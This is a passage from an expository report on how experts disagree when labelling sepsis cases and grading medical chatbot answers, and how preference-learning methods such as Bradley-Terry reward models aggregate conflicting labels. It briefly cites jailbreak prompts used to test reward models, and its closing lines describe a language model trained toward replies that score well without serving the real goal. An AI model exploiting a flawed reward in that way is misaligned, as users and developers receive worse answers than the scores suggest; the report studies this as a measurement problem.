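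The score had an AUROC of 0.81 against the majority's verdicts, and 0.84 when the company counted only patients on whom all three physicians agreed. A majority judged 151 patients septic, but only 84 of those verdicts were unanimous, so more than two in five of the positive labels rested on a two-to-one vote. A majority vote among three trained physicians can still be reliable when they disagree this often. When new panels judged 70 of the patients again, they reached the same result for 67 or 68 of them.

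In 2026 Bayesian Health's product became the first continuous sepsis monitor with FDA clearance, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). It monitors every adult patient, including those nobody suspects of having sepsis. To label encounters for sepsis, a computer program first set aside those with no signs of infection and related organ dysfunction, and physicians judged the rest. The public summary (FDA, 2026) does not name the definition of sepsis they used.

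The monitor flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. The company had aimed to show with statistical confidence that the rate was above 80%, but it missed that goal. The FDA still cleared the product, based on the results as a whole. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, the legal test was whether the monitor was "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market, in this case ImmunoScore.

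### Predicting something easier to observe

A developer could also avoid the dispute by designing the alert to predict general deterioration instead of sepsis. Such an alert predicts events like death, a move to intensive care or the use of a ventilator, whatever the cause, so nobody has to decide whether the patient has an infection. Scores trained on sepsis already predict some of these events. In the ImmunoScore study, 5% of patients in the lowest risk category moved to intensive care within 24 hours, compared with 55% in the highest. None of the 232 patients in the lowest category died in hospital, compared with six of the 33 in the highest.

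Most of these events still depend on what doctors decide. Two equally ill patients may get different labels because only one of their hospitals has a free intensive-care bed. If prompt antibiotics keep a patient from deteriorating, the training data label her as low risk even though she needed treatment. Death is harder to dispute, but it comes too late for many purposes, and no warning could have prevented some deaths. A doctor who receives a general warning must also still work out whether to give antibiotics.

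Algorithms trained on care costs for programmes that help patients with complex illnesses show how badly a target can go wrong even when it is easy to observe and agree on. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer explains that developers liked cost because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning. But *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because poorer access to care had kept their costs down. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

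Nobody disputed the costs, and anyone who checked only how well the model predicted them would have found little wrong. Transfers to intensive care could mislead in the same way wherever some patients find it harder to get a bed. A developer who chooses deterioration as the target would need to check it against another sign of how ill patients were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost.

### Missed cases and unnecessary treatment

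An alert can help patients without matching the best definition of sepsis. Version 1 of Epic's model, which was trained on billing codes, did poorly in several accuracy tests, yet deaths fell where Cull and colleagues studied it. If that benefit is real, it may have come from prompting staff to reassess some very ill patients. By the same reasoning, fewer deaths with COMPOSER would not show that its version of Sepsis-3 is correct.

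Researchers also have to choose how to measure outcomes. One outcome in the San Diego study was "ICU-free days", the number of days out of 30 that a patient spends outside intensive care. A patient who dies in intensive care scores 0, and so does one who spends all 30 days there and then recovers, though few patients would regard those as equally bad.

A harder choice is how many people to treat unnecessarily in order to catch one more case. The San Diego researchers did not study what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need. Bayesian Health's figures give an idea of the numbers. Of the monitor's 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, a PPV of 11.7%. If staff treated every flagged patient, the flags would do more good than harm only if

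$$\frac{\text{benefit of a correct flag}}{\text{harm of a false flag}} > \frac{1{,}895 - 221}{221} \approx 7.6$$

In practice staff examine the patient first, so a false flag often takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time, and a ratio of 7.6 may be easy to reach. That is less obvious when a false flag leads to a week of unneeded antibiotics. Better studies could measure how many deaths an alert prevents and how many drug reactions and resistant infections it causes, but they could not determine how many resistant infections, some of them in future patients, are worth accepting to prevent one death.

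Developers make this choice whenever they set a threshold. At the threshold Bayesian Health tested, its monitor missed 48 of 233 cases, although a company executive said in a press release, quoted by CIDRAP, that "missing a single case is catastrophic". Prenosis, which makes ImmunoScore, set the boundary of its lowest risk category so that half of the patients without sepsis would fall above it, because roughly half of such patients already receive antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. A hospital that thinks its doctors prescribe too many antibiotics could accept every result in Prenosis's study and still want a different boundary.

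## Do experts agree when they grade language models?

When doctors disagree about sepsis, a hospital can at least count how many patients die. A chatbot's developer, however, rarely learns whether a user who wrote that life feels pointless went on to get help, so developers rely on experts' grades to train and compare models.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists practised the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing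 which model had written each answer.

| Factor | ICC | Average from rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
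| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and all eight factors have ICCs below that threshold. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises them only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

A low ICC can also mean that the answers were all about equally good. In an extreme case from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the four raters agreed most about the models whose behaviour hardly changed, but their agreement statistic for those models was negative because there was almost no variation in what they rated. Something similar may have lowered the ICCs for harm, where most averages were above 4. It can't explain the result for boundaries, where two of the averages were 1.69 points apart.

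The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more on dangerous topics. Their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from their mean for answers to suicidal users, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned one of these topics, but the average for hallucinations was also 0.60, the same as for suicide.

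On boundaries, the raters agreed less often than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of −0.20. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 to which rater A gave a 4. Alpha can be negative even when raters ignore the answers. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they never agree, but two scores drawn at random from all their scores would match half the time. C's scores came close to this pattern, so the negative figure doesn't have to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, as Jafari and colleagues interpret it.

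### What the interviews explain

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed the three psychiatrists, who described different outlooks. Rater A first asked of each answer, "could this hurt someone?", and mostly passed those that couldn't. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and never try again. C stressed that advice which suits one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot had reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

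The wording of the scale probably contributed to this disagreement, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that it is a conflict of values that no better measurement would remove. The scale defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. A more explicit scale would probably have brought their scores closer together, but its writer would have had to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

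Jafari and colleagues also misread C's harm scores. They took the high scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would fit a psychiatrist who was strict throughout. On their scale, though, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger. C's views may still be coherent, since an answer can be harmless and also cold and careless about its limits. But the error shows how easily a researcher can fit a story about someone's outlook to a set of scores.

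### 186 physicians and HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied a much larger set of grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions. A physician reads a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then marks whether the answer meets the criterion. The data contain 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

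To find why the marks varied, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that adjusted for each physician's strictness and each criterion's difficulty. Stable differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the marks, and differences between the 34 criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

It would be wrong to read that 81.8% as disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas do describe it as a kind of noise. Their model has no adjustment for the case itself, so the remainder includes the ordinary fact that some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The published figures allow a rough correction. If physicians marked 77% of criteria as met at random, two of them would split on $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35.4\%$ of cases. They actually split on 22.5%, so

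$$\kappa \approx 1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} \approx 0.36.$$

Two physicians who grade the same case therefore share roughly 36% of the variance, and about 64% is disagreement. Differences in overall strictness, at 2.4%, are still a very small part of that disagreement.

Other factors explained the disagreement no better. Removing the grades of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed on their cases. A program given a numerical summary of each case's full text predicted which cases would divide physicians no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

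Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Recognised medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 0.82 to 1.25), possibly because physicians can agree both that medicine has no settled answer to a question and that a good reply should admit it.

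The finding suggests that some of the disagreement could be reduced, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't hold the criterion fixed, and prompts that lack context may come with criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the answer asked for the right details. None of the categories concerns values, so we can't tell from the table whether disagreements about values are rare.

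### Nine experts and their own earlier scores

Neither of these studies asked anyone to grade the same answer twice, but *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) did, in a very different field. Nine experts (three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry) scored AI-written business proposals based on patents. They scored each proposal on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customer need, market size and competitive advantage. Lin, Hirota and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores on 438 proposals held back for testing.

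About three months after the first round, Lin and colleagues asked the experts to score some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while another 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point, on scales with four or five levels. They don't say how many scores they compared, but all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the number could be as small as eight.

The model imitated some experts much better than others. Without any adaptation, it gave an expert's exact score between 2% and 34% of the time. After training on a few of the expert's own scores, it did so 22% to 46% of the time. The researchers also tried a lighter method that edits selected parts of the model, first using only the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's own account of how they score made the results worse for seven of the nine experts.

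Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't fully put their standards into words, or that the standards they described afterwards differed from the ones they had applied. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews, which also came after the ratings. But a small model may simply be bad at using a written description.

Their results for the six qualities are harder to interpret. Averaged over the editing experiments, the model matched 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that qualities are harder to learn when judging them takes outside knowledge or a value judgment. But random guesses on a five-level scale would match about 20% of the time, so the model must have kept giving a score for innovativeness that the experts seldom chose. The 4% is therefore better evidence of how the model tends to score than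 of how hard innovativeness is to learn.

A companion study of the same kind of proposals supports the same conclusion. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas of 0.33 and 0.46 for innovativeness in two technical fields, among the highest in its data, compared with −0.03 and −0.28 for technical validity in those fields. Experts agreed relatively well on innovativeness, the quality on which the small model performed worst.

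The companion study also has the best evidence that experts have lasting personal standards. Hirota and colleagues showed a model up to nine past scores and asked it to predict an expert's score for a new idea. Its predictions were usually better when the past scores came from that expert than when they came from others. Some of this advantage could come from learning how strict the expert is. But the researchers also compared which ideas each expert and the model placed above their own median, and strictness has little effect on this comparison. The expert's own scores still helped on five of the six qualities. An expert can evidently have a recognisable standard and still change a proposal's score from 3 to 4 between spring and summer.

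### Professional outlooks and stable differences

The psychiatrists' disagreement seems to come from differences between the individual raters, whereas in HealthBench it hardly matters which physician is grading. Much of this conflict arises because HealthBench's 2.4% figure measures only a physician's overall strictness. A physician who insists on disclaimers but forgives vague advice may have an average pass rate, and would then add nothing to that figure. Rater C had a mixed profile of this kind and was the strictest of the three psychiatrists on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm.

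HealthBench does contain a trace of such profiles. Borgohain and Mariathas ran a further analysis that allowed each physician to be strict about some criteria and lenient about others. This halved the share of variance credited to the criteria, which would mean that such profiles account for about 8% of the variance, more than three times the share for overall strictness. The case-level remainder stayed the same, so most of the disagreement is still unexplained.

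The psychiatrists' outlooks may not explain a good deal of their disagreement. On active listening, their average scores differ by at most 0.4 points, so differences in strictness can explain little of the disagreement, yet the ICC is only 0.30. Most of that disagreement must be about particular answers, as it is in HealthBench. Overall agreement is also fairly similar, with an ICC of 0.27 for all the psychiatrists' ratings and a kappa of roughly 0.36 for HealthBench, though the two statistics are only loosely comparable.

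The number of raters matters too. A and B differ by only 0.28 points on boundaries, so with another psychiatrist in C's place, boundaries might not have stood out at all. Among 186 physicians, one person with C's standards would barely change the rate of disagreement. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Three raters are enough to show that such a clash can occur, but too few to show how common it is.

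The biggest difference may be the task. The psychiatrists had to decide what good boundaries are, while HealthBench's physicians decide only whether an answer meets a criterion that is already written, which they can do even if they don't think the criterion is a good one. If a criterion required the chatbot to say that it is an AI, A and C could both mark an answer that doesn't say so as "not met" and still disagree about whether the omission matters.

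### When a detailed form produces agreement

Narrowing the grading task can raise agreement, as it did for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early trial in which 15 clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on what they were judging. The developers later revised the scoring guide into a 30-item form about specific things a chatbot did or failed to do. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues trained six clinicians to use the form on 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, and they disagreed on about 25% of ratings.

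The improvement is large, and it came on a topic where the psychiatrists disagreed more than on most. The form may not explain all of it, since the conversations were new and all six clinicians worked for the company that ran the study. When the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between the best rating and the worst. This is partly because the most serious problem a clinician ticks decides the whole rating, so a single item can move an answer from one end of the scale to the other.

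The form also settles the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI gets "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Six clinicians who apply that rule will give the same grade whether or not they think the rule is right, much like the trained chart reviewers in sepsis studies.

Agreement varies just as widely in areas of medicine other than psychiatry. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* reports ICCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for two specialists who graded answers about sexually transmitted infections. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* reports an ICC of only 0.11 for five clinicians who graded answers about those diseases.

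Experts also disagree when they grade text written by people. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the overall quality of advice on diabetes. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.15 for a chatbot's answers and 0.05 for answers written by clinicians, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers sometimes report only the percentage of matching grades, which looks better than kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. In HealthBench, a similar agreement rate of 77.5% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.36.

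### A study that could separate outlooks from noise

Suppose two physicians disagree about whether an answer gives enough emergency advice. The one who marked it "not met" may always require a phone number, or may have read the answer in a hurry. HealthBench doesn't show which explanation is right, because 94% of its cases have exactly two graders and nobody graded a case twice. More graders would show how opinion divides, but not whether each physician would give the same mark again.

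Repeat grading would show that. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two physicians mark a given criterion as met for a given answer. If their momentary lapses are independent, then averaged over many cases

$$\text{disagreement with each other} = \text{disagreement with oneself} + \text{average of } (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

The last term is the stable part. In HealthBench the left side is 22.5%. If physicians changed 20% of their marks when they graded the same cases again, only 2.5 points would be stable. If they changed 5%, the stable part would be 17.5 points, and most of the disagreement would come from physicians who consistently see particular cases differently.

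Nobody knows which figure is closer. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary variation could make up 20% to 40% of the case-level remainder. They base this on pathologists who repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time when they re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells, but reading a biopsy is a different task from grading a chatbot. The business experts' repeat scores can't settle the question either, because Lin and colleagues don't report how often two experts differed on the same proposals.

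A better study could use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to language models as raters. Every rater would grade every answer more than once, so that researchers could estimate each source of variation separately. For example, thirty psychiatrists could each grade the same 100 answers twice, at least a month apart and in a different order. That would produce 6,000 grades for each factor, about a tenth of the number of marks in HealthBench.

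Stable differences would not prove that the psychiatrists hold different values, because a psychiatrist can also misread a scale the same way every time. The psychiatrists should write down their outlooks before they start, so that researchers can use them to predict who will mark down which answers. They should grade both broad qualities, such as boundaries, and narrow criteria, such as whether the chatbot said it was an AI. They could then grade the answers again with clearer scales and more details about the user. Disagreements that disappeared when they learned more about the user would have been reducible. If A and C agreed on every narrow criterion, repeated their earlier scores for boundaries and still differed in the way their stated outlooks predicted, the remaining dispute would be about what a chatbot ought to do.

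## What does training do with labels that conflict?

When experts' labels conflict, what a model learns depends on the loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. Most classifiers use log loss. If a model predicts that a case is positive with probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$ when the rater's label is positive and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is negative.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters would label the case positive. The average penalty and its slope are

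$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The slope is zero only when $p = q$, where the penalty is lowest, so the best prediction is the share of raters who label the case positive. A developer can train on that share or on one randomly chosen rater's label at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the two methods have the same expected objective.

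This result is a theorem that assumes plenty of data, a model flexible enough to give each kind of case its own probability, and inputs that don't reveal who the rater was. The last assumption can easily fail. If two hospitals label by different rules and the records show which hospital a patient was in, the model can learn both rules and switch between them.

### When 60% of raters use one rule

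Suppose 60% of raters apply rule B, 40% apply rule A, and nobody makes a mistake. A well-trained model then gives four different scores. The table shows which scores set off an alert at each of three cutoffs.

| Patient meets | Score | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 1.0 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Only B | 0.6 | Alert | Alert | Silent |
| Only A | 0.4 | Alert | Silent | Silent |
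| Neither | 0.0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the alert applies rule B to every patient, and the 40% of raters who support rule A have no effect on it. A low enough cutoff flags anyone who meets either rule, and a high enough one flags only those who meet both. No cutoff produces rule A with this pool of raters, but if 55% of them supported rule A, a cutoff of 0.5 would apply it to every patient.

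Many developers take a majority vote on each case before training. The model then learns rule B, and a hospital can no longer get a different rule by moving the cutoff. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats this as a general drawback of building one objective into training instead of learning probabilities and choosing afterwards. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on majority votes with training on the share of raters who chose each label, using three datasets where people disagree. Training on the shares was at least as accurate, and it brought predictions 32% closer to the raters' actual split, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

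Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the split in their labels. But a model can also give a score of 0.6 because information is missing. For example, a patient may lack a laboratory result that shows sepsis under both rules in 60% of similar patients. The model gives this patient the same score as one who meets only rule B, although the test would settle only the first patient's label.

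### Looking for one hidden truth

Averaging gives every rater the same weight, although some make more mistakes than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that every case has one true label and that a rater's chance of giving each answer depends only on that label. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, it also assumes that raters' answers are independent of one another given the true label.

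*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation as two alternating steps. The first uses the current estimates of raters' error rates to estimate how likely each case is to be truly positive. The second treats those probabilities as correct and uses them to update the error rates and the overall share of positive cases. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. This can work better than a majority vote when raters share a definition but make different kinds of errors.

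The calculation goes wrong when raters hold different definitions. Of the 1,000 invented patients from the start of this report, 60 are septic under both rules, 60 only under rule A and 20 only under rule B. Suppose six raters apply rule B and four apply rule A, all without mistakes. If the calculation starts from the majority vote, it converges on rule B as the truth and estimates that the six B raters make no errors. Each A rater appears to miss 25% of septic patients (20 of 80) and to wrongly flag 6.5% of the others (60 of 920).

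All four A raters wrongly flag the same patient once in 15 non-septic patients, because they are following the same rule. If their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 55,000.

The calculation can also start by assuming that a patient is septic if any rater said so. It then converges on that answer. Likelihood, the method's measure of fit to the labels, is higher for that answer than for rule B, even though none of the ten raters uses that definition.

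More data would not help, because the method is designed to find a single true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found the same conflict in real annotations when the aim was to train on the full distribution of labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) instead treats labelling as a kind of vote, since raters may do more than report an objective truth with some error. A vote needs a voting rule, and preference learning already contains one.

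### How comparisons become scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two options. It gives each reply a score $u$ and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depend only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Because each response has the same score for all raters, the model can only represent differences in raters' values as random variation in their choices.

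Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, which they call hidden context, the fitted scores rank replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best-fitting scores rank replies by their actual average win rates. At the best fit, no small change in a reply's score reduces the loss, which happens only when the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two orders must match. The underlying equation dates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

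The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for every reply. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that the theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model.

Real reward models can't set each reply's score independently, because the same parameters score every reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and others about reward models that add up weighted features of a reply. Such a model can score one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the voting rule behind the training, which an actual reward model follows only approximately.

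### Three replies and 100 raters

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Each rater always chooses the reply they rank higher.

| Reply | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score, although 60% of raters put X first and X beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known property of Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers puts Y's score about 0.31 above X's, so the reward model predicts that raters choose Y over X 58% of the time, but they actually choose X 60% of the time.

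If the developer removes Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. Y was ahead only because everyone preferred it to Z, so the choice of replies to show raters helped determine the target.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that near-duplicates have a similar effect. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. If the 100 raters see one Y, one Z and four wordings of X that they like equally, each version of X averages 54% and Y averages 52%. X now wins because the model that wrote the replies paraphrased it more often.

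Cleaning the data can also change which reply wins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each pair to its majority choice before they fit the scores. This amounts to using a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. X wins both of its contests, so it gets the highest score.

Raters who understand the system can exploit it. If the 60 who prefer X falsely report the order X, Z, Y, then Y's average drops to 40% and X wins. Some voting rules give people no reason to misreport their preferences. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides.

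Y may still be the better choice, since no rater ranked it last and 40 ranked X last. Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable, which its critics say rewards blandness. A developer might want a suicidal user to get a reply that no psychiatrist thinks is terrible, but applying the same rule to poems could remove whatever made the best one distinctive.

### How strongly people feel

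The rankings don't show whether X or Y does more good on average, because they don't record how much each rater benefits from a reply. Suppose that benefit runs from 0 to 1. If the 60 raters get 1 from X and 0.9 from Y, while the other 40 get 0 from X and 1 from Y, then Y has the higher average, at 0.94 against 0.60. If instead the 60 get only 0.1 from Y and the 40 get 0.8 from X, the rankings stay the same but X has the higher average, at 0.92 against 0.46.

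Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always choose the reply they prefer, no algorithm given only anonymous comparisons can always rank replies by average benefit, however much data it has. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which hurts the few students who need them far more than it helps the rest.

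They also prove that preference learning does rank replies by average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary mistakes may roughly meet these conditions, but differences in values usually don't, because they favour some replies over others.

### Learning a range of scores

To handle conflicting labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores with a probability for each. The range is wider for a reply that divides raters than for one that they all moderately like.

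The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models were not given the standard used for each pair. The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

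| Training data | Score used | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each reply by the low end of its range improved the results, so that a reply needed a decent score under both standards. Using the range's average did worse than using an ordinary single score. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.

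The method can also reveal that raters disagree systematically. In one version, the reply explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. But a wide range of scores doesn't show why raters differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues count missing information, inconsistent choices and opposed values all as hidden context. Using the low end of the range is also a value judgment, because it lets the least satisfied raters decide. In other cases, that could mean rejecting every reply that a small group dislikes.

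### How much benefit can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can get. They define distortion as the highest average benefit any allowed model could provide, divided by the average benefit the trained model provides. A distortion of 2 means people get, on average, half the benefit that was possible.

They assume that each person's benefit from a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses between replies by a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. Even with unlimited data, if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

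$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If people would choose the best possible reply over the worst 99% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34. The loss arises because people's choices only weakly reflect how strongly they feel. At this value of $\beta$, someone who gains 0.1 more from one reply chooses it 61% of the time, and someone who gains 1.0 more chooses it 99% of the time. The second person cares ten times as much but moves the win rate only about four times as far from 50%. A large group with mild preferences can therefore cancel out a small group with a lot at stake.

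Standard preference learning can do worse than $D$. Its worst-case distortion is at most $D^2$, or about 5.5 in this example, if training can change the language model without limit. In practice developers keep the model close to its original version, and the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The worst case has no upper limit if the two replies in each comparison are not drawn independently. The exponential result relies on raters mostly comparing replies that the original model would rarely produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared replies come from the original model.

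Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, achieves $D$ exactly, with or without the limit on change. Instead of using scores, it looks for a model whose replies would win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed model. With the 100 raters, it would choose X. In the first version of their benefits, X gives an average of 0.60 and Y would have given 0.94, so the method with the better guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case.

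Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which a second comparison from each rater makes a large difference. If each rater makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences. Under certain conditions on the structure of people's preferences, a second comparison lets the developer work out how many people of each type there are. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that people value replies by weighing a set of features, and obtains bounds that don't get worse as the number of replies grows.

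Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model treat groups of users differently. They prove that one model can achieve the bound $D$ for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires the list in advance, along with each user's group memberships. It could serve two hospitals that define sepsis differently, but it could not help a single hospital decide whether a particular patient counts as having sepsis.

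### Optimising an imperfect rating

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. A sepsis alert only scores the patients it receives, but a language model writes the replies that get scored, so training it for high scores can lead it towards replies whose ratings match the real goal least.

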